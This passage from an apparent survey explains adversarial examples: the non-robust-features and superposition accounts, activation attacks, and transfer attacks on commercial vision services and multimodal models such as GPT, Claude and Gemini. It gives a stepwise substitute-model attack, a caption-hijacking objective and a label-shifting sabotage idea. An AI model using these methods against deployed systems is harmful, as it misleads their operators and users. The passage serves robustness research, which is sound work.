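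Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer pointed out that networks can learn to classify images from their finest detail alone, another example of useful patterns that people cannot interpret. They also argued that robustness research should look beyond small perturbations, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed perturbations that fool one network without using anything other networks have learned. He trained a ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random starting points, then searched for a perturbation that minimises

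loss(f(x + δ), t) + average over the ten networks of loss(fᵢ(x + δ), y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong class t, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct class y. Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the search, counting only those it classified as t. He also repeated the experiment with fixed relabelling. The budgets were 8/255 for L∞ and 2.5 for L2.

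| Attack | Fools attacked network | Transfers to new network | Agreement with correct labels after relabelling | Agreement with shifted labels after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they barely transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the correct classes. He concluded that ordinary PGD finds features, but that "bugs" (errors peculiar to one network) are also abundant.

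The PGD rows also qualify the original result. Under the L∞ attack, the new network agreed more often with the shifted labels than with the correct ones. Whether a network relies more on the faint patterns or on the visible animals therefore depends on how the perturbations are computed.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with slight random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9 on this task. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels caused the vulnerability, because it forces the network's output to change abruptly near the mislabelled images.

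Real datasets contain wrong labels too. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020) found several in MNIST and CIFAR and identified them as one cause of adversarial vulnerability. They add that removing these labels does not make a network robust.

Engstrom and colleagues did not dispute Nakkiran's results. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because networks would still use fragile patterns that help them classify correctly. The relabelling experiment supports this more limited claim. It shows that perturbations from a standard attack can contain enough information about a class to teach a new network part of the task, but it cannot show what share of all adversarial examples work this way.

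Nakkiran points out that the experiment also implies a way to sabotage training. The labels are only names, so one can shift them all back by one place. Someone who perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image by an L2 distance of 0.5, and left the labels correct, could make the trained network call cats birds and dogs deer. By the figure above, the network would mislabel 43.7% of test images in this way.

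### Does learning predict transfer?

Ilyas and colleagues tested the link to transfer by training five architectures on the images with fixed new labels, which had been perturbed using a ResNet-50. They also trained each architecture on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by the transferred attacks, and the same held for targeted attacks. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since models don't learn from them and they don't transfer between models.

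The trend covers only five architectures, and its two measurements are closely related. An attack transfers if other networks already respond to the pattern in the perturbation, and relabelling works if a new network can learn that pattern and recognise it in ordinary photographs. Nakkiran's search removed whatever the ten other networks responded to, so one would expect it to eliminate both transfer and the relabelling effect. The trend is still good evidence that attacks transfer because of shared patterns, since bugs that happened to coincide in two networks would not help a third classify unaltered images. It does little to explain why networks learn the same patterns.

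### Other training objectives

If the fragile patterns were simply part of the data, a network should benefit from them regardless of how it learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using two other kinds of training set that Ilyas and colleagues had introduced.

Each image in a "robust" set is made from two photographs, the second chosen at random. The second is adjusted until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responds to both in the same way, and the result is given the first photograph's label. A "non-robust" set is made the same way with an ordinary network, but the adjustments are so slight that each image still looks like the second photograph.

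Li and colleagues trained networks on these sets either with ordinary labels or with one of three objectives that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches of an image, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation, using the labels of the same set, and tested it on ordinary images. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what the same method achieved with natural photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

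| Training objective | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest figure across the four objectives was 79.1% with the robust set and 30.7% with the non-robust set. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than "real" features.

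The design of the test causes part of this gap. An image in the non-robust set looks like one photograph but has the label of another. A method that doesn't use labels gets no signal to learn the faint pattern instead of the visible, irrelevant photograph.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by computing fragile patterns for networks trained without labels, starting from random noise so that the images contained no second photograph. A new network trained on patterns from a contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with contrastive learning, but only 18.71% with ordinary training, even though ordinary training uses the labels. This is better evidence that networks trained with different objectives learn different fragile patterns.

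Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training objectives, even when the architecture was the same. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, perturbations designed to raise the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, whereas an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78%. The setup of the attack also matters, since a simpler version that only pushed the network's representation of the altered image away from that of the original reduced accuracy to 33.20%.

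These results limit the features account but do not refute its explanation of transfer. Networks share fragile patterns when both their data and their tasks are similar. Mamede and colleagues' results for deepfake detectors only partly fit this explanation, because sharing an architecture also raised the transfer rate.

Li and colleagues also questioned the claim that removing fragile patterns from the data makes a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on the robust version of CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 21.85% against L2 perturbations of 0.5, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.90% for adversarial training. Using AutoAttack, Li and colleagues measured 18.93%, fairly close to the original figure, but only 12.37% against L∞ perturbations of 4/255. Without data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering images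 during training, robust accuracy against the L2 attack was only 8.24%. Cleaning the data therefore makes a network more robust, but far less so than adversarial training does.

### The same mistake or a different one

Two networks that misclassify the same perturbed image should tend to choose the same wrong class if the perturbation contains patterns of a particular class, but would often choose different ones if it merely damaged the image. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues measured how often the networks agreed on CIFAR-10 and two other ten-class datasets in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). They counted only images that both networks originally classified correctly and whose altered version fooled the source network, which was used to create the perturbation.

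Most errors on the target networks matched the source network's mistakes. Across targets, the rate of matching mistakes correlated with the overall transfer rate at above 0.99. On a dataset of 100 aircraft types, random errors would match the source's about 1% of the time. With a ResNet-18 as the source and a VGG-16 as the target, between 6.0% and 9.8% of the errors from targeted attacks matched. Untargeted attacks produced more matches.

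Even two networks with the same architecture and the same initial parameters made different mistakes about 20% of the time under a one-step targeted attack on one dataset. Larger perturbations led the networks to make the same mistake more often, but did not reduce the number of different mistakes.

Waseda and colleagues also use features to explain why two networks can misclassify the same adversarial example differently. A perturbed photograph of a cat may contain faint "dog" and "frog" patterns, which the two networks may weigh differently. The supplement to their paper, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, gives a linear example with 1,000 features, each of which only weakly predicts the label. One classifier gives the features steadily increasing weights, and the other uses the same weights in reverse order. Both are over 99% accurate, and the cosine between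 their weights is about 0.5. If an attacker flips the signs of the first 500 features, the first classifier is still right about 93% of the time and the second only about 7%.

The researchers extended the relabelling experiment to look for two sets of patterns in the same image. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image so that a ResNet-18 predicted one randomly chosen class and a VGG-16 predicted another, which worked for 95.4% of the images. They then trained new networks on these images, labelled with either the class chosen for the ResNet-18 or the one chosen for the VGG-16.

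| Labels used in training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes chosen for the ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Classes chosen for the VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

Three of the four accuracies on ordinary test images are far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the same perturbation contained useful patterns of two classes. The fourth, 10.2%, is no better than guessing, although Waseda and colleagues write that all the results exceed chance. A new ResNet-18 also scored only 11.0% on one set of labels made for a pair of VGG-16s, but 63.5% on the other set from the same pair. This suggests that some training runs failed, since a ResNet-18 can evidently learn patterns computed on a VGG-16.

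They also predicted that attacking several networks at once would reduce different mistakes, because the perturbation could use only patterns that the networks have in common. Adding a DenseNet-121 to a targeted attack on a ResNet-18 raised the number of same mistakes on a VGG-16 from 426 to 842 out of 5,000 images, and lowered the number of different mistakes from 250 to 216. However, the combined attack fooled the ResNet-18 much less often. Among the examples that did fool it, the share that led to same mistakes on the VGG-16 rose from 9.3% to 28.0%, and the share that led to different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. The rise in same mistakes fits the features account, but the evidence on different mistakes is weak.

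Waseda and colleagues leave open whether some of the shared and differing mistakes have a cause other than features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes such a cause, superposition inside the network, which would also suggest a different interpretation of the relabelling result.

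## Experiments on models' internal representations

The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations can carry useful patterns from the data, but it does not show how a network stores those patterns. Several groups have looked for a cause of adversarial examples in the way networks store them. Their main candidate is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

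### Three concepts in a plane

A layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in space. On a common view, a network represents a concept such as fur as a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more fur the network registers. (Researchers call these concepts "features" too, but they are directions inside a network, whereas the features of Ilyas and colleagues are functions of the image.)

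Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three concepts, with these directions:

- fur: (1, 0)
- stripes: (0, 1)
- wheels: (0.71, 0.71)

To read a concept, the network multiplies each activation by the matching component of the concept's direction and adds up the results. A plain furry animal produces activations of (1, 0), which give readings of 1 for fur, 0 for stripes and 0.71 for wheels. The false reading for wheels is called interference. The network can suppress it by subtracting 0.8 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. The wheels reading is then 0 for the furry animal but remains positive, at 0.2, for a car.

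A tiger has both fur and stripes, so its activations are (1, 1). Its wheels reading is 1.42, or 0.62 after the subtraction, three times the reading for a car. If such combinations are rare in the training data, these errors add little to the training loss, but an attacker can produce them on purpose.

In general, if concept i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the reading of concept j is

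aⱼ + the sum over all other concepts i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

The false readings depend on both the number of directions and their arrangement. If wheels had the direction (0.71, −0.71), the contributions of fur and stripes would cancel, and the tiger's wheels reading would be 0.

An attacker can also change many concepts slightly. Suppose 100 directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squares of one direction's overlaps with all 100, including itself, then add up to 5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an L2 perturbation of the concept strengths can move a reading √5 (about 2.2) times as far as one of the same size could if the directions were perpendicular.

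In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of numbers through a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. These networks store more concepts per dimension when more of the numbers are zero. When perturbations were limited to 10% of the average input norm, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of concepts per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains.

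### Attacks on a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues studied superposition in a classifier trained on their task, in which each class has a group of input numbers and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest sum. The network linearly compresses the input into a bottleneck of m activations, then computes k class scores from them, where k is larger than m. It classifies over 95% of inputs correctly. After training, all the numbers in a class's group shift the bottleneck activations in roughly the same direction, and the network computes the class's score from the activations' component along that direction.

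Let W be the matrix that maps the input to the bottleneck, and let w_s and w_t be the directions along which the network reads the original class s and the wrong class t. The L2 perturbation that most raises the score of t relative to s is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Each input number changes in proportion to the overlap between its class's direction and the difference w_t − w_s. If all the directions were perpendicular, only the numbers for classes s and t would change. In superposition, the attack can also use evidence for unrelated classes.

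The three directions in a plane show how this can cause an error. In an example with three classes, each class has one input number as its evidence, and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). For the input (0.4, 0.5, 0), the second class is correct, and the scores are 0.40, 0.50 and −0.07. If an attacker changes only the third number, raising it to 0.1, the scores become 0.47, 0.43 and 0.03, so the network chooses the first class even though the second number is still the largest.

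The perturbations that PGD found on these networks closely matched the formula, although the average cosine fell from 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions to 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Perturbations from Square Attack, which uses no gradients, matched much less closely, with a cosine of 0.55 for 90 classes.

The high cosines alone are weak evidence for superposition. In a linear network, the formula gives the gradient of the score difference whether or not the directions overlap, and PGD follows that gradient. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

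Changing the width of the bottleneck is a better test. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example. Stevinson and colleagues also kept the width fixed and added classes, and the table shows the resulting robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.2.

| Width of bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
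|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two, so the number of classes cannot explain the whole decline. Adding classes might still make the task harder to solve robustly, even without superposition. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction perpendicular to the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's input numbers.

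Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they do not claim that it is necessary. They suggest that it may matter most in networks with little capacity and be a secondary factor in others.

### Why the same attack works on two networks

If interference causes these errors, an attack should transfer between networks that arrange their concepts in the same way. This arrangement depends partly on the data. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tend to use perpendicular directions for concepts that often occur together, where interference would do the most damage, and opposite directions for concepts that never occur together.

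Stevinson and colleagues varied these correlations across three kinds of data. In the first, all the input numbers were independent. In the second, classes came in pairs whose numbers became active together. In the third, the classes formed a circle, and neighbours on the circle were often active together. For each kind, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

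| Input data | Similarity of arrangement | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Correlated around a circle | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity between two networks is measured by listing the cosines between class directions in each network and correlating the two lists. The example here has six classes in two dimensions. Pairing fixes only the angle within each pair, while the circular correlations fix the order of all the classes.

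Two networks can have the same arrangement even if one is a rotated copy of the other. If Q is a rotation, the second network has QW in place of W and Qw in place of each w, so its best perturbation is

(QW)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = WᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The rotation cancels, and the same change to the input is best for both networks.

The networks behind the 5% figure all learned the same task from the same kind of data, and all were vulnerable, so learning the same useful evidence was not enough for attacks to transfer. The 98% figure is harder to interpret. When neighbouring classes are often active together, evidence for one is also a statistical clue to the other, and the networks might share a reliance on that clue as well as an arrangement.

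### Image classifiers with and without compression

Stevinson and colleagues then trained several image classifiers from scratch with a bottleneck before the last layer. For each successful attack, they made two lists with one entry per class. For the first, they used gradients with respect to the pixels to estimate how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score. For the second, they calculated the overlap between each class's weight vector in the last layer and w_t − w_s, the difference between the weight vectors of the target and original classes. The second list therefore depended only on the last layer's weights. In one attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

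The table shows the average correlation between the two lists at a budget of 2/255. It leaves out the original and wrong classes, which would match in any successful attack.

| Bottleneck dimensions per class | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
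| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Compression can also arise without a deliberate bottleneck. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes a network use fewer dimensions. When it was raised from 0.1 to 2.0 in the CIFAR-10 transformer, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Some of this correlation follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. The network computes every class score from the bottleneck activations, so a perturbation can change a score only by changing those activations. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, few directions of movement turn "truck" into "car", and most of them lie fairly close to w_t − w_s. The two lists would then be similar regardless of what made the network vulnerable.

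Robust accuracy is a more direct test, and it barely depended on the size of the bottleneck. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the transformer correctly classified 57.6% of unaltered images and 11.5% of attacked ones. With ten dimensions, it correctly classified 89.1% and 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the larger bottleneck raised accuracy on images with blur, noise or weather effects from 50.2% to 77.2%, so the vulnerability to attack is not just due to a general lack of capacity.

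But the same figures suggest that interference in the last layer is not the main cause of the network's vulnerability. Of the images it originally classified correctly, the network still classified about 20% correctly after the attack with the tightest bottleneck and about 15% with the widest, so removing the compression did not make it more robust. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment did not control for it.

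### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, adversarial training might reduce superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested both whether superposition affects robustness and whether adversarial training affects superposition. They used toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 concepts and 20 hidden units.

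First, they varied how often each concept was active in the data, which changes how many concepts a network stores. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to the attack that Elhage and colleagues had designed correlated at about 0.99 with the number of concepts per dimension. Vulnerability to a gradient attack also rose overall, but it dipped when the concepts formed pairs with opposite directions. In such a pair, one concept gives the other a negative reading, which the network sets to zero.

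Then they kept the data the same and trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks stored fewer concepts per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the pair they compared most closely, interference was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. In toy networks, then, superposition and robustness each affect the other.

Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a much larger set. More superposition should make this reconstruction worse. Across four ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with L2 perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error.

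Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for this other than reduced superposition, but Shi and colleagues object that they did not test for confounding factors. For example, robust networks also have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, so their activations may be simpler in ways unrelated to overlapping concepts. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge the more basic limit that they could not change superposition directly in a real network, and so could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

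Another measure gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted how many directions a network effectively uses. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total activation, the count is

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Four directions with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

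Adversarial training sometimes raised this count and sometimes lowered it. In small networks trained to classify digits or clothes, the count up to doubled with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the later ones. The increase in the later layers disappeared when the researchers made the network a quarter as wide. They suggest that a network adds concepts as a defense if it has spare capacity and otherwise has to drop some.

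This contradicts the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition, but it may still be compatible with the idea that interference causes errors. F measures how many directions a network uses and how evenly it uses them, not how much they overlap, so a wide layer could represent more concepts with less harmful interference. The measure also depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's concepts, as Bereska and colleagues acknowledge.

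In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features. He trained a toy network on 100 features, multiplying 30 by 6 to make them strong and 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Under adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity he tried. Under ordinary training on the two sparsest datasets, it kept all 100.

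This result would connect the two explanations, but the experiment's design made it likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 on these data, while the weak features never exceeded 0.2. An attack could easily outweigh them, so representing them would have helped the network little. Elimadi also notes that reconstructing a list of numbers is far simpler than classifying real data.

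### Attacks on activations

An attacker with full access to a network can perturb its activations instead of its input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that input perturbations can transfer between networks but activation perturbations usually cannot.

Their argument starts with a network that computes activations φ(x) from the input and then an output f(x) = w · φ(x). A second network has the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is

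(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

so the two networks compute exactly the same function. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both, however differently they represent it.

Now add a perturbation δ to the activations instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's changes by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

These are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w. In the plane of fur, stripes and wheels, suppose the second network's directions are the first's turned by 90 degrees, so that fur has the direction (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second. Adding (1, 0) to the activations then means "more fur" in the first network but not in the second.

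The best L2 perturbation against the first network points along w. The fraction of its effect that transfers to the second network is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, this is the cosine between two random directions in H dimensions, which has mean 0, variance 1/H and an average absolute value of about √(2/(πH)). With 512 activations, the transferred effect is on average about 3.5% of the original in size, and half the time it has the wrong sign.

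The proof gives a better explanation of why attacks on activations fail to transfer than of why attacks on inputs do transfer. It assumes that the two networks compute the same function, but separately trained networks agree only approximately, and the proof leaves unexplained why they agree on altered images that neither has seen. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

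They tested the prediction on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy and differing only in their random seeds. For 20 images of one class, they searched for a single perturbation that would make a network label all of them as another chosen class. They applied it to the pixels or to the activations of one of four layers, and computed it on one, three, five or seven networks at once.

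Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations worked as well as pixel perturbations on the source networks but much less well on the others, and using more source networks did not help. Activation perturbations applied to the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

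The L∞ budgets were between 0.25 and 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest of these is about 64 brightness levels, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The experiment therefore supports the contrast between pixels and activations, but it provides little evidence about transfer when perturbations are small enough that people might overlook them.

Language models showed the same pattern. Attacks written as ordinary text can transfer between models, but perturbations of one model's internal activations rarely affected independently developed models. These perturbations did transfer among 13 versions of the same model that had received different further training. The average cosine similarity between two versions' activations for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

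Many open models that accept both pictures and text use a learned converter to turn a picture into activations for a language model. Gupta and colleagues found that different converters produced very different activations from the same picture, so a perturbed picture acts more like an attack on activations than like an attack on text. This may explain why two earlier studies failed to transfer image attacks between such models. When Gupta and colleagues perturbed the activations after the converter, the attacks could transfer. They studied only models built this way, so claims about attacks on closed multimodal models need separate evidence.

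### Superposition or non-robust features?

Superposition and non-robust features are compatible explanations of adversarial examples, and both attribute transfer partly to similarities in training data. Ilyas and colleagues propose that different networks learn the same fragile patterns because similar datasets contain them. Stevinson and colleagues propose that networks trained on similar data arrange their concepts in similar ways, which makes the concepts interfere with each other in similar ways.

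The accounts differ about what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by how the data and the permitted perturbations affect it, so any network that relies on such a feature is vulnerable, however it stores the feature. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same concept can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how the direction that represents it overlaps with other directions. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling result in a similar way, suggesting that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful computations, but they did not test this explanation.

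An experiment could separate the accounts by keeping the data fixed and removing interference throughout a network. If superposition is the main cause, the network should become much more robust without adversarial training. If non-robust features are the main cause, it should stay vulnerable for as long as it uses them. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), a study of language models, raises the question of whether forcing concepts to be more nearly perpendicular would improve robustness. Bereska and colleagues likewise propose limiting superposition through a network's design and then measuring robustness. Earlier layers can still superpose concepts when compression is removed only from the last layer, as in the CIFAR-10 transformers.

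When Stevinson and colleagues adapted a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10, the class directions were about equally spaced, but their order differed at random between training runs. These networks share their pretraining and data but not the arrangement of their last layer, so attacks should transfer poorly between them if that arrangement governs transfer, and well if shared patterns do. The benefit of shared pretraining in the deepfake detectors of Mamede and colleagues suggests that they would transfer well, but Stevinson and colleagues did not report transfer rates.

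## Attacks on deployed systems

In the laboratory, researchers usually choose the source and target models and can inspect both. On a commercial service, the target is whatever model the company is running. Tests on such services show whether attacks work under conditions the researchers did not arrange, but the results are harder to explain.

### What the tester cannot see

When an adversarial example fails against a deployed service, the tester sees only the service's answer and usually cannot tell why. The service's model may rely on different patterns from the source model. The service may also have shrunk or compressed the image first, which can erase part of the perturbation, or the company may have replaced the model since the attack last worked.

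The answers can also be hard to score, as Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) found in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. When they sent Amazon's image service a handwritten zero, it returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", each with over 96% confidence, but not "zero". For a photograph of a baseball, it ranked "Sports" and "Sphere" above "Baseball". None of these labels is wrong, but a laboratory test that checks only the top label would count both answers as errors.

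### Substitute models trained from a service's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can build a source model from a service's answers alone. They called it a substitute. For a service that reads handwritten digits, the method works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of digits, about ten of each kind.
2. Ask the service to label them.
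3. Train a substitute on these labels.
4. Make a new version of each image by moving every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the image's label.
5. Ask the service to label the new images, add them to the set, and train the substitute again.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 digit images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, and the service's answers for them help the substitute copy the service's decision boundary. The substitute learned nothing useful from random noise images.

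Papernot and colleagues then ran FGSM on the substitutes with an L∞ budget of 0.3. A model hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. When the researchers drew the starting digits on a laptop trackpad, the rate was still 78.72%, although that substitute recognised only 67% of ordinary digits. With 800 labels and a logistic regression substitute, the misclassification rates were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes similar attacks on Amazon and Google in which the attacker did not know what kind of classifier the service used.

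We can infer little from these rates about the models that companies train for their own products. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST digits to each service, which trained a classifier on them. The Google service they used was meant for customers' own data, as *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out, whereas Google trained its Cloud Vision service on large amounts of its own data. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, which is linear and easy to attack. The perturbation budget of 0.3 was also large, at about 77 of 255 brightness levels, although the digits remained legible.

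Papernot and colleagues also used the substitute method to expose a weak defence. They trained a digit classifier of their own on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM examples computed on the classifier itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, but those computed on a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time, a sign of gradient masking. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, both rates fell below 1.4%.

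### Cloud vision services

Mao and colleagues attacked models that companies had trained themselves. They tested four services with 180 combinations of source model, training method and attack. They used 200 photographs for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces by gender. The L∞ budget was 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, and at that budget they could see mild noise in some of the images.

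For the object task, they listed the labels that each service might reasonably give to each of ten classes. They counted an error if the service returned none of these labels above a set confidence. They also counted how often the service returned the same wrong class as the source model, whether or not it also returned a correct label.

The table gives the results for ResNet source models. The FGSM column combines the effects that Mao and colleagues estimated in a regression.

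| Service | Errors, average of nine attacks | Errors, FGSM | Errors, random noise | Same wrong class as source, average of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | about 30% | 39.1% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | about 26% | 36.7% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | about 14% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | about 14% | 25.4% | 9.7% |

Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the services, because they chose the labels by hand and set different confidence thresholds.

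The random noise moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1. Mao and colleagues drew new noise until it fooled the source model, up to 1,000 times. This method used no gradients, and its perturbations are about as large as FGSM's in both L∞ and L2, yet it caused more errors than FGSM on every service. They conclude that transfer depends on the perturbation's L2 norm, which had a correlation of over 0.8 with the error rate. But noise of this size may cause errors simply by damaging the photograph. The last column is better evidence of shared weaknesses, and its rates are only 3% to 10%.

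Several rules from laboratory studies failed on these services:

- Simpler source models were not generally better. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on objects. Among VGG networks, the one with 16 layers caused about 8 percentage points more errors than those with 11, 13 or 19.
- No architecture was consistently the best source, though an earlier study had favoured VGG.
- Pretraining the source lowered the error rate by about 2 points but raised the rate of matching mistakes by about 2 points.
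- Making the source model more confident in its wrong answer, as measured by the gap between logits, often did not help.

The rule that single-step attacks transfer better than their many-step versions did hold. The result on simple source models conflicts less with earlier work than it seems to, because Mao and colleagues varied the number of layers, whereas Demontis and colleagues had found that strongly regularised models, whose loss varies little between training runs, make better sources.

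The choice of service explained about 65% of the variation in error rates, and the choice of attack another 24%. The depth of the ResNet explained almost none. An attacker therefore has little control over the most important factor, and results from testing one service tell a researcher little about other services.

### Captions from closed multimodal models

Recent tests target commercial models that accept both images and text, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. These models answer in sentences, so the attacker has no fixed list of classes from which to pick a target. Instead, the attacker picks a goal image and perturbs a different photograph, trying to make the model describe that photograph as if it were the goal image.

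The attacker uses several public image encoders as source models. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and images with similar content tend to get similar features. The basic attack searches for a perturbation δ that makes the features of the altered photograph x + δ resemble those of the goal image g in every encoder at once:

minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the sum over encoders m of weight_m · [1 − cos(f_m(x + δ), f_m(g))]

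Here f_m gives the features from encoder m, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

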